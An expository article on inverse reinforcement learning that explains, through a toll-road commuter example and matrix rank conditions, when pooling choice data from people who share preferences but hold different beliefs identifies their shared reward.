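# Pooling data across people who share preferences but hold different beliefs about the world

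## How beliefs and preferences combine in a person's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what a person wants from a record of what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer specifies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Economists also work on the inverse problem, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at much the same mathematics despite their separate origins.

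Knowing people's reward, and not just their habits, makes it possible to predict what they would do in circumstances nobody has seen yet. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little over time to show the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. This is the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of.

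Choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. A driver who pays a toll every morning may care a great deal about punctuality, or she may care only moderately and overestimate how much the toll road helps. Her choices would be the same in either case. One remedy is to pool data from many people, assume they share the same preferences, and use the differences in their beliefs to infer those preferences. Another is to assume that people share the same beliefs and allow their preferences to differ. Both require a model of how a person's beliefs and preferences produce a choice.

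### From rewards and beliefs to a choice

A state $s$ is the situation in which a person chooses, and an action $a$ is one of the options available there. The reward $r_i(s,a)$ represents person $i$'s preferences as a number measuring how much they want each combination of state and action. The next state $s'$ is usually uncertain, and $T_i(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that person $i$ assigns to reaching it after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These believed probabilities, which may be wrong, are the person's internal dynamics. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

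The person scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever she expects it to take her:

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i(s'|s,a)\, v_i(s')$$

She then chooses with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. This is the soft-optimal policy:

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q_i(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q_i(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

The noise level $\lambda$ governs how loosely her choices follow the scores. Near zero she takes the best action almost every time, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit she picks at random. The value function $v_i(s)$ is what being in state $s$ is worth to her, a smoothed maximum over the scores of the actions available there:

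$$v_i(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q_i(s,a)/\lambda\}$$

Scores depend on values and values on scores, which looks circular, but the equations have exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges on it. Taking the logarithm of the policy and putting in the expression for $v_i$ gives the choice equation:

$$\lambda \log \pi_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{T_i}[v_i(s')] - v_i(s)$$

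Given a value for $\lambda$, an observer can estimate the left side by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. The observer can't see anything on the right side directly, because it is all in the person's mind.

The real dynamics of the world do not appear in this equation. They affect which states the person reaches, and so which situations an observer sees her in, but once she is in state $s$, the only dynamics that affect her choice are the ones she believes in, $T_i$. Her beliefs enter the equation twice, explicitly in the expectation and implicitly in $v_i$, because she values future states by what she thinks she could achieve from them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation, but its $T$ is the environment each expert really acts in, and the paper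 assumes that the expert plans optimally for it. The algebra only requires the probabilities the planner used, so believed dynamics can replace real ones without changing any step.

The noise in a person's choices can be interpreted in two ways. In the IRL literature, she gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices, so she prefers to randomize. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy. Economists instead assume that she always takes the action that is best for her, but that her reward includes temporary influences the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a phone call to make. If those influences are drawn independently each time from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the two interpretations give exactly the same choice probabilities. In both, multiplying all rewards and $\lambda$ by the same number does not change behaviour,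 so setting $\lambda = 1$ only fixes the unit of reward.

### One person's choices fit many rewards

Suppose an observer knows a person's policy perfectly, and her beliefs, discount factor and noise level too. The reward is still out of reach. The observer can write down any value function at all, even one drawn from a hat, and solve the choice equation for the reward:

$$r_i(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_i(a|s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{T_i}[v_i(s')] + v_i(s)$$

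Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that for every choice of $v_i$ there is exactly one such reward, and that the observed policy is soft-optimal for it. Rolland and colleagues start from this theorem, which leaves the observer free to choose one number per state. With ten states and two actions, for example, the observer must find twenty rewards, but the policy supplies only ten independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten numbers free, one per state.

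Setting $v_i$ to zero everywhere gives an extreme example of this problem. The reward becomes $\lambda \log \pi_i(a|s)$, which describes a person whose only preference is to choose each action as often as she already does. Rawat and Rust point out that this "trivial estimator" fits the behaviour perfectly.

The freedom to change a person's reward without changing her behaviour is usually called reward shaping. Suppose a woman at home thinks that some action gives her a 0.8 chance of being at the office by nine, with $\gamma = 0.9$. An observer subtracts 10 from her reward for arriving by nine and adds $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$ to her reward for taking the action. The observer also adjusts the reward for every other action in proportion to the chance she thinks it gives her of arriving by nine. Her scores for the actions at home stay the same, so her behaviour does too. In general,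 an observer can pick any function $h$ of the state and add $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{T_i}[h(s')] - h(s)$ to the reward without changing the policy.

The cancellation holds only under the beliefs used to set the size of the bribe. If the woman comes to think her chance is 0.5, she expects a discounted charge of 4.5, but the bribe, now part of her supposed reward, stays at 7.2. Two rewards that no amount of past data could distinguish can therefore predict different behaviour once beliefs change, which is a practical problem for anyone using an inferred reward to forecast.

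Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, found that people's choices don't determine their utilities (the economists' word for rewards) even when their beliefs about the world are correct. They assumed that beliefs match the true transition probabilities exactly, an assumption they call quite strong, so that an economist can infer the beliefs from the data. To recover the utilities, the economist must also assume the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences on choice, and the person's present and future utilities for one reference option. Different assumptions about these three yield different utilities, all of which fit the data.

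Researchers commonly supply the missing information with an outside fact, called an anchor. Exactly one number per state is missing, so if the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, the remaining rewards follow. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor fits past behaviour just as well, but its estimated rewards and forecasts may both be wrong.

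### A commuter and a toll road

A small example shows the same difficulty with only a few numbers. Every morning a commuter chooses between a toll road and a free road. She believes that the toll road raises her chance of arriving on time by $d$. Being on time is worth $u$ to her, and $c$ is her dislike of paying the toll. With $\lambda = 1$, and with the discount folded into $u$, the choice equation for the toll road minus the choice equation for the free road gives her log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities:

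$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{toll})}{\pi(\text{free})} = d\,u - c$$

The value $v(s)$ of her starting point has dropped out, since it is the same whichever road she takes.

Suppose $d = 0.5$ and she takes the toll road on about 73% of mornings, which is a log-odds of 1. Her behaviour could be explained by $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, by $u = 2$ and $c = 0$ (a commuter who does not mind the toll), or by $u = 10$ and $c = 4$ (one who hates the toll but hates being late much more). Every pair with $c = 0.5u - 1$ fits equally well. This is another case of shaping, because her choices stay the same if the value of punctuality rises by any amount and the dislike of the toll rises by half that amount.

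If roadworks convince her that the toll road adds only 0.1 to her chance of being on time, then by the same formula she will take it on about 35% of mornings under the first pair, 55% under the second, and 5% under the third. A road authority planning its toll income would want to know which prediction is right. It can't tell from her past choices alone, but it could if it also had data on a second commuter with the same preferences and a known, different belief.

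In the same example, an observer who uses the real dynamics instead of the believed ones can misjudge the commuter's preferences. Suppose the toll road's true advantage was 0.1 but the commuter thought it was 0.5. An observer who knows that $c = 1$ and assumes she is well informed solves $0.1u - 1 = 1$ and concludes that punctuality is worth 20 to her. The correct answer is 4, because her choice reflected a mistaken belief about the road, which the observer misread as a stronger preference for punctuality.

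The inference can also run from known preferences to unknown beliefs. Given $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, a log-odds of 1 implies $d = 0.5$. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of where professional tennis players aim their serves. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Using this reward and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, Anderson and colleagues could recover how the players thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning. The reward is not so obvious for commuters, or for most people in most situations.

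### Sharing rewards, sharing beliefs

An analyst with data on many commuters has to decide what the commuters have in common. The four cases are shown here with the log-odds of commuter $i$ in each.

| | Beliefs shared | Beliefs individual |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shared | $d\,u - c$. All commuters take the toll road equally often. | $d_i\,u - c$. Commuters differ because they expect different things of the toll road (the shared-preference assumption). |
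| Reward individual | $d\,u_i - c_i$. Commuters differ because they want different things (the shared-belief assumption). | $d_i\,u_i - c_i$. Commuters may differ for either reason or both. |

If commuters share both rewards and beliefs, observing a thousand of them is no better than observing one for a thousand times as long. The estimate of the log-odds improves, but the ambiguity remains. If both rewards and beliefs are individual, each commuter adds one observed number and three unknowns. The shared-preference assumption is attractive because, if the $d_i$ have been measured, a hundred commuters provide a hundred log-odds with only two unknowns, $u$ and $c$. Without those measurements, each extra commuter adds an unknown $d_i$ along with the extra log-odds.

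*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes the best-known case for shared preferences, proposing that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The reason was mostly methodological. Stigler and Becker thought that attributing a difference in behaviour to tastes ends the search for an explanation, so they looked instead for differences in prices and incomes, broadly defined. For instance, someone who listens to more good music than her neighbour need not like music more. Past listening may have given her the skill to get more out of each hour, which Stigler and Becker treat as a lower price of appreciation. They did not claim to have proved their hypothesis, which they thought could not be proved directly and should be judged by the explanations it yields. They did not include beliefs as such among their explanations. The shared-preference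 assumption keeps their common tastes but uses beliefs, rather than prices and incomes, to explain differences in behaviour.

The assumption of common beliefs goes back to game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, Part I*, mostly analysed players whose differing probabilities could all come from a single distribution that each player had updated on private information. In Part III (1968), he argued for modelling games this way unless there was special reason not to. Economists adopted this idea, which became known as the common prior assumption, so widely that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why they accept personal utilities so readily but personal probabilities so reluctantly. Morris (1995) later devoted an essay, *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, to that question.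 Aumann's own answer was that tastes are inherently personal, while a probability estimate can be biased or unbiased, so it makes sense to ask an expert how likely rain is but not what to enjoy.

A common prior is a weaker condition than the shared-belief assumption. As Aumann stressed, people with the same prior can hold different probabilities once they have learned different things. Two commuters may share a prior about traffic and still differ in $d$ because only one of them heard the radio this morning. They have the same internal dynamics only if they also have the same information. An economist who accepts both Harsanyi's common prior and Stigler and Becker's common tastes therefore arrives at the shared-preference case, in which every difference in $d_i$ comes from differences in what the commuters have heard.

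## How differences in known beliefs identify a shared reward

Suppose the commuter who thinks the toll road adds 0.5 to her chance of being on time has a neighbour who thinks it adds only 0.1. The two want the same things, so they share one value of punctuality $u$ and one dislike of the toll $c$. The commuter takes the toll road on about 73% of mornings, a log-odds of 1, and her neighbour takes it on about 35%, a log-odds of $-0.6$. An observer who knows both beliefs can write down two equations:

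$$0.5u - c = 1, \qquad 0.1u - c = -0.6$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $c$ and leaves $0.4u = 1.6$. So $u = 4$, and either equation gives $c = 1$. Among the pairs that fit the commuter's behaviour, only this one also fits her neighbour's.

With more commuters, the observer can regress log-odds on beliefs. Each commuter's log-odds, plotted against her belief $d_i$, fall on a line with slope $u$ and intercept $-c$. Two commuters with different beliefs are enough to determine the line, and the observer can use a third to check it. If the third believes in an advantage of 0.3, she should take the toll road on 55% of mornings. If she takes it on 80%, no single pair of $u$ and $c$ fits all three people. She may have different preferences from the others, or the observer may have her belief wrong. If everyone holds the same belief, all the points share one value of $d$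 and the observer can't determine the slope.

The calculation also assumes that the two commuters' choices are equally noisy. If the neighbour's noise level is 2 and the commuter's is 1, the second equation becomes $0.1u - c = -1.2$, and the answer changes to $u = 5.5$ and $c = 1.75$. Pooling therefore requires a shared reward and noise levels that are either equal or known.

### From one choice to a sequence of choices

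The toll-road example is easy because being on time is worth the same $u$ to both commuters. In a longer sequence of choices this stops being true, even for people with the same reward. Suppose two employees care equally about money, but one thinks promotions go to punctual people and the other thinks they go by seniority. The first will value arriving on time more, because she expects it to help her get promoted. Each person therefore has her own value function $v_i$, and the observer has to infer every $v_i$ along with the reward.

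Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two people can still be enough to identify the shared reward. Their theorem is about agents who face different real transition probabilities or have different discount factors, but the same proof works with each person's believed probabilities $T_i$.

The starting point is the formula that gives a reward from one person's policy and value function. Since the two people share the reward, both versions of the formula must produce the same number for every state and action:

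$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[v_1(s')] = r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[v_2(s')]$$

The observer can now drop the unknown reward from the middle and collect the policies on one side:

$$\Big(v_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[v_1(s')]\Big) - \Big(v_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[v_2(s')]\Big) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}$$

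The right side compares how often the two people take the same action in the same state, which the observer can count. On the left side, the observer knows the beliefs and the discount factors, so only the values are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. Each combination of state and action gives one equation. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 equations for 20 unknown values, ten per person. With five actions, there are 50 equations for the same 20 unknowns.

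To see whether the equations have a single answer, it helps to stack them. Let $T_{i,a}$ be the square table of person $i$'s beliefs about action $a$, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. With $k$ actions, the whole system is

$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_1} & -(I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_1}) \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_k} & -(I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_k}) \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{pmatrix} = \lambda \begin{pmatrix} \log \pi_2(a_1|\cdot) - \log \pi_1(a_1|\cdot) \\ \vdots \\ \log \pi_2(a_k|\cdot) - \log \pi_1(a_k|\cdot) \end{pmatrix}$$

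Once the observer has solved for $v_1$, the formula for a single person gives the reward.

Adding the same number $b$ to every reward raises all of person $i$'s values by $b/(1-\gamma_i)$ and changes nobody's behavior. Observed choices can therefore identify the reward at best up to an additive constant, and predictions about choices do not depend on that constant.

### When the equations have one answer

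Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[w_1(s')] = w_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[w_2(s')] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

holds only when at least one of the functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ is constant. If two people's problems pass this test, then either no shared reward fits both of them or the data identify the reward up to a constant. The first outcome is the counterpart of a third commuter who lies off the line.

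Each side of the equation in the definition is a shaping, meaning a change to the reward that would leave one of the two people's behaviour unchanged. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition as the absence of any non-trivial shaping that works under both sets of dynamics. Suppose the reward for reaching the office by nine is cut. The compensation needed to keep a person's behaviour the same depends on how likely she thinks she is to arrive on time, so two people with different beliefs need different amounts. A shared reward cannot contain both amounts, so a change that leaves one person's behaviour the same alters the other's. The definition needs two functions because different shapings for the two people could, by coincidence, produce the same change to the reward.

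Rolland and colleagues objected that this condition is hard to check, and pointed out that Cao and colleagues had not checked it in their own experiments. They replaced it with a test that a computer can run. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, in the sense that no column is a combination of the others. Two people with a shared reward identify it up to a constant if and only if

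$$\text{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. (Flipping the sign of the second block of columns leaves the rank as it was.) The matrix has $2|\mathcal{S}|$ columns, one for each unknown value, and the harmless constant always costs one. Rolland and colleagues proved that their rank condition is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition, and also that it is necessary. If the rank is any lower, there are rewards that differ by more than a constant and fit both people perfectly.

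The policies do not appear in the matrix, so an observer who knows what people believe and how patient they are can check, before recording any choices, whether those choices would identify the reward.

The test extends to more people. For three, the matrix gets a third block of columns, and the required rank is $3|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. Each person alone leaves undetected a family of reward changes with one free number per state. For a group, only the changes in every member's family stay undetected. A new member can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, and someone with the same beliefs and patience as an existing member does not shrink it. Three people may succeed where any two of them would fail, for example if the first two disagree about the roads and the third disagrees with them about the trains.

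Rolland and colleagues tried the test on simulated agents. In one experiment, they randomly generated transition probabilities and rewards for problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The required rank is 35, and they got 35 for all 100 random seeds. Random differences in beliefs seem to be enough for identification almost every time, so when it fails, the likely reason is some structure in what people agree about.

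In another experiment, agents walked around a square grid of 100 cells, choosing to go up, down, left or right. A step went to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one with probability 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. Both had a discount factor of 0.9. The reward combined a value for each cell with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The rank condition held, and the calculation returned the true reward up to a constant. The agents can be read as two people who cross the same icy square but disagree about how slippery it is. An observer can use the difference in their routes to work out which parts of the square they like and how much they mind walking in each direction. As in all of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, the observer had the exact policies and transition probabilities of agents who follow the model perfectly. The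 result therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how many choices of real people an observer would need.

### People who differ only in patience

Two people may agree about everything in the world and still differ in how much they care about the future. This can be enough too. For two people with the same transition matrices $T_a$ and different discount factors, Rolland and colleagues reduced the test to

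$$\text{rank} \begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1} - T_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ T_{a_1} - T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

The discount factors have dropped out, so with perfect data any difference in patience is enough, provided the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions where this condition fails. In every state, both actions have the same chance of leading to the third state, and they differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between the first and the second. Nobody can therefore choose between a higher and a lower chance of reaching the third state. The full matrix for two people then has rank 4 instead of the required 5, whatever their discount factors are.

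Suppose an observer has data on only one person but knows that her reward depends on her state and not on her action. Cao and colleagues had already found the condition under which this knowledge identifies the reward, and it is equivalent to the condition for two people who differ in patience.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of patience numerically, using a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted a reward to one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. Each time, the model fitted the agent's policy almost perfectly but the reward was wrong. When they added a second agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, the fit was again almost perfect, but the procedure now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. Errors were about a tenth of their earlier size, and the remaining error came from the optimisation algorithm.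 Goodness of fit alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

They also worked out a simple case. The state is a single number, the action pushes it up or down with some random error, and the reward is a quadratic function of both. One agent's policy then leaves only two numbers free, apart from the constant. As a free number varies, the possible rewards trace out a straight line. A second agent who, in their words, "disagree[s] on some combination of the dynamics and discount rate" supplies another line. If the lines are not parallel, they cross at most once, and the crossing point is the shared reward. If they don't cross, no shared reward fits. In this setting, the lines are never parallel when two agents differ only in their discount factors.

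Economists usually count patience as part of a person's preferences. Here it is a separate quantity, and the observer has to know its value for each person. An observer who wrongly assumes that everyone is equally patient will attribute differences in behaviour caused by patience to beliefs or to the reward.

### What nobody's choices can reveal

Some features of the world, such as the weather, change regardless of what people do. Rolland and colleagues call such a feature an exogenous variable, meaning that its next value depends only on its present value. They proved that if the state includes one, the full reward cannot be identified, even up to a constant, however many people's data are pooled.

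Suppose the observer adds 5 to every reward on sunny days. A commuter who expects a lot of sun will now expect a higher total, but the increase is the same whichever road she takes, so her choice of road doesn't change. The same is true of a commuter with a very different forecast. The observer can therefore add one constant to all rewards in sunshine and another to all rewards in rain without changing anyone's choices. Those choices can still show how much people want an umbrella when it rains, but not whether they like rain.

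The toll-road example has the same gap when written as a sequence with three states: at home, at work on time, and at work late. The commuters always go home after work, so they alternate between home and work whichever road they take, and the time of day works like the weather. The two commuters' equations have a rank of 4, while full identification needs 5. The observer can correctly recover the value of punctuality and the dislike of the toll. But adding any number to all the rewards at home and any other number to all the rewards at work would not change the commuters' behavior, so the observer can't tell from the data whether they would rather be at home or at work.

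This result applies only if everyone in the group believes the variable is beyond their control. Suppose one member wrongly thinks she can bring on rain by washing her car. How often she washes it on dry days depends partly on how she feels about rain, and since the group shares a reward, her behavior is evidence of how everyone feels about rain. If the observer knows about her false belief, her behavior can therefore help identify a part of the reward that the behavior of people with accurate beliefs leaves undetermined.

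### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

An observer who only wants to forecast behaviour may not need the missing part of the reward. For example, people can't affect the weather, so predicting which road they will take tomorrow doesn't require knowing whether they like sunshine. Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when such a forecast is safe. They considered two observed agents and a third whose dynamics and discount factor are known but whose behaviour is not. If the dynamics represent beliefs, the third agent could be a new person, or one of the first two after she has learned something.

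Any reward that fits the first two will correctly predict the third if every reward change that is invisible in the first two people's behaviour is also invisible in the third's. If $A_{12}$ is the stacked matrix for the first two people and $A_{123}$ the one for all three, this comes down to

$$\text{rank}(A_{12}) = \text{rank}(A_{123}) - |\mathcal{S}|$$

The third person adds $|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly that number, her equations determine her own values but add no information about the reward, so the first two people's data already determine everything about the reward that matters for predicting her behaviour. Otherwise, some reward fits the first two people perfectly but predicts the wrong behaviour for the third.

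Data from two of the commuters are enough to predict how a third will choose between the roads, whatever she believes about traffic. But if their employer starts letting people decide how often to come in, the same data aren't enough to predict how often they will. That depends on how they compare being at home with being at work, which can't be inferred from their choices between roads.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy version of their grid. The state now included the wind's direction as well as the agent's position, for 400 states in total, and the wind pushed the agent one extra step. Each agent faced a different distribution of winds. Because the wind is exogenous, meaning the agents cannot control it, full identification was impossible. Adding agents narrowed the set of possible rewards up to the fourth agent, but not beyond. With four or more agents, the recovered reward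 also gave the right policy under wind distributions that none of them had experienced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions. If that is right, a group needs to hold about as many different forecasts of an uncontrollable variable as the variable has values. When the agents differed in discount factor instead of wind distribution, two were enough to predict a third with another discount factor.

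Behavior at two levels of patience does not always predict behavior at a third. Rolland and colleagues proved that it does if the transition matrix of at least one action commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking this action before or after another leads to the same distribution of states. On a grid, moving left then up is the same as moving up then left, except at the edges. The prediction still succeeded there despite this exception. The condition fails in the three-state example because the two actions do not commute.

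Their last setting was a standard model of a firm, which they name after the economists Strebulaev and Whited. Each period, a manager chooses one of 20 investment rates. The firm's capital depends on investment and depreciation, while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what the manager does. The model has 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, which makes 400 states. The two firms differed in the volatility of their productivity shocks, which was 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. The condition for prediction still held for a third firm with a volatility of 0.6, 15 times the higher of the other two.

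Productivity alone cannot explain a shortfall of that size. It takes 20 values, which leaves 20 constants free and would still allow a rank of 780. Part of the remaining shortfall must come from what the managers agree on. Although they disagree about productivity, which they can't control, they have the same beliefs about how investment changes capital, which they do control. An observer can therefore shape the reward with any function of capital without changing either manager's behavior. A group of people who think in similar ways could easily have many differences of opinion but few that help identify what they want.

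### Restricting the reward

Stronger assumptions about the reward can also make up for the missing information. Researchers often assume that it is a weighted sum of a few known features, $r(s,a) = w^\top f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $w$. The commuter's reward has this form, with two features, being on time and paying the toll. With $d$ features, Rolland and colleagues' test requires a larger matrix, which includes the features, to have rank $2|\mathcal{S}| + d - 1$. If no combination of the features is constant, the rank can be $2|\mathcal{S}| + d$, in which case the data identify the reward exactly, with no free constant. This is why the two commuters' data gave exact values, $u = 4$ and $c = 1$.

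The procedure identified the reward in the investment model only when it was given features. The manager's true reward is the firm's output, plus the capital left after depreciation, minus the cost of investment. Given only the assumption that the reward was some weighted sum of these three quantities, the procedure reached a rank of 803, which is $2 \times 400 + 3$, and recovered the weights of 1, 1 and $-1$. The list of features does for a group what an anchor does for one person, and it carries the same risk, because the identification result doesn't guarantee that the list is right. If the manager also enjoyed running a large company, a calculation that left this out could attribute the enjoyment to one of the three listed features.

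### Earlier and later results

The idea of identifying a reward from behavior in several settings predates these theorems. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a machine that acts for one human in a series of tasks. The human has the same underlying reward in every task, and the machine knows each task's dynamics and any additional task-specific reward. The human's policy is assumed to be optimal, with no noise.

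If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the human's reward by bisection. It sets up an environment where, in every state, the human can either stay forever or move to a reference state worth 0. It then adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes which option the human takes. Each choice shows whether the human's own reward for that state is above or below a threshold. The machine then adjusts each state's threshold and repeats the test, covering all states in each task. The number of tasks grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, about ten tasks are enough to find each of them to within 0.001.

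If the machine can't choose its tasks, there is no such guarantee. The same task might come up every day, and the machine would learn nothing more about the reward after the first day. But it wouldn't need to, since it could copy what the human did. Amin and colleagues showed that the number of tasks on which such a machine makes a serious mistake is at most of the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown parameters in the reward. An observer of people with different beliefs is usually in a similar position, because the observer can't choose what those people believe. An experimenter who can give people information is closer to a machine that chooses its tasks.

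Cao and colleagues typically need only two settings where Amin and colleagues need a series, because they assume that people's choices are noisy. A person who always takes the best action reveals which action she prefers but not by how much. A soft-optimal person sometimes takes the second-best action, and how often she does so shows how close it is in value to the best. Rolland and colleagues extended the results to other kinds of noise, so the noise need not follow the exponential formula. But the results do not cover people who always take the best action, or who do so except for an occasional random slip, because how often they choose each action does not show how much better one action is than another.

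Cao and colleagues also showed that observing one person can be enough if she faces a deadline, her reward doesn't change over time, and the observer knows what the final state is worth to her. With fifteen steps to go she plans far ahead, and with one step to go she hardly plans at all, so observing her at different stages is like observing several people with the same reward. Later, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, gave matrix tests for problems with a deadline, including those with rewards built from known features. They report that their check for the strongest form of identification runs in polynomial time, while the time needed for Cao and colleagues' version grows exponentially with the number of steps.

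One of Shehab and colleagues' examples, a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15 steps, passed the test when the agent could sometimes stay where it was, but failed when it always had to move. The likely reason is the same as for the home and office commuters. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard and every step goes to a neighbouring cell, the agent alternates between black and white whatever it does, so its behaviour can't show whether it prefers one colour.

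As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still list identification among the foundational challenges that economists and machine-learning researchers share. The theorems on multiple agents settle the part of that problem in which the observer knows what dynamics each agent is planning for.

### People with different beliefs in one environment

The algebra of these theorems still holds when believed dynamics replace real ones, but the observer has to get the probabilities from a different source.

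In the original setting, Cao and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often the observer sees each action in each state lead to each next state. With enough data, the estimates converge to the true probabilities. The agents plan with these same probabilities, so the observer has all the inputs to the equations. When people with different beliefs share one environment, the same count gives the real dynamics, which are the same for everyone, but not $T_i$, the dynamics that person $i$ believes in.

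If an observer uses the real dynamics for everyone instead of each person's beliefs, the two halves of the stacked matrix become copies of each other for two people with equal discount factors, and the rank falls to $|\mathcal{S}|$. In a problem with ten states, the rank is 10, but identification needs 19. The equations will also usually have no solution, because two people with the same reward, beliefs, patience and noise would behave identically, and these two do not. The observer is likely to attribute the difference in behavior to different preferences, although it comes from different beliefs.

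Two further difficulties arise only when agents are not well informed. First, a person may believe in states that never occur. If a commuter avoids a bridge because she thinks it might collapse, her choice depends on the value she puts on being on a collapsing bridge, but the observer will never see what she does there. That value is an unknown with no equations of its own. Second, beliefs can change while the observer is collecting data, but the equations assume that each person plans as if $T_i$ were final. A commuter who takes the toll road every morning will probably notice how much time it saves. If she expects to notice, she has a reason to try the road that does not appear in her equation. Differences in belief are likely to last longest where people get little feedback.

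An observer can also use a known change in one person's environment or beliefs. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert whose environment changes over time could replace several experts, provided that the expert adapts and the reward stays the same. A person who learns something could do so too. If the commuter thinks the toll road adds 0.5 before the roadworks and 0.1 afterwards, this gives the same two equations as the pair of neighbours. The observer then only has to assume that one person's preferences have stayed the same for a few weeks, which is easier to accept than that two people have the same preferences. In both cases the observer needs the figures 0.5 and 0.1 and can't get them from watching the road or from the choice data, so they have to come from another source, such as asking people what they expect.

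## Why more people do not help when their beliefs are unknown

The observer could work out the neighbours' shared preferences from their log-odds of 1 and $-0.6$ only by knowing that they believed in advantages of 0.5 and 0.1. If the observer doesn't know either belief, the true values, $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, still fit, but so do other values of $u$ with the same $c$. For example, $u = 8$ fits if the neighbours believe in advantages of 0.25 and 0.05, and $u = -4$ fits if they believe in advantages of $-0.5$ and $-0.1$. With $u = -4$, both neighbours want to be late and are willing to pay the toll because they think the road will delay them.

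The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the road authority convinces both women that the toll road adds 0.3, they will take it on 55% of mornings if $u$ is 4, on 80% if it is 8, and on 10% if it is $-4$.

Observing more commuters doesn't remove the ambiguity. However many there are, the observer can pick any $c$, and any $u$ other than zero, and then choose a belief for each commuter $i$ that matches her log-odds $\ell_i$:

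$$d_i = \frac{\ell_i + c}{u}$$

### What the choices still reveal

The observer does learn something about how the commuters' beliefs compare. For any three commuters, $u$ and $c$ cancel out of the ratio

$$\frac{d_3 - d_1}{d_2 - d_1} = \frac{\ell_3 - \ell_1}{\ell_2 - \ell_1}$$

If a third commuter has log-odds of 0.2, her belief lies halfway between those of the two neighbours, whatever those are. The observer can compare the sizes of the gaps between people's beliefs, but doesn't know the beliefs themselves and isn't even sure which are higher.

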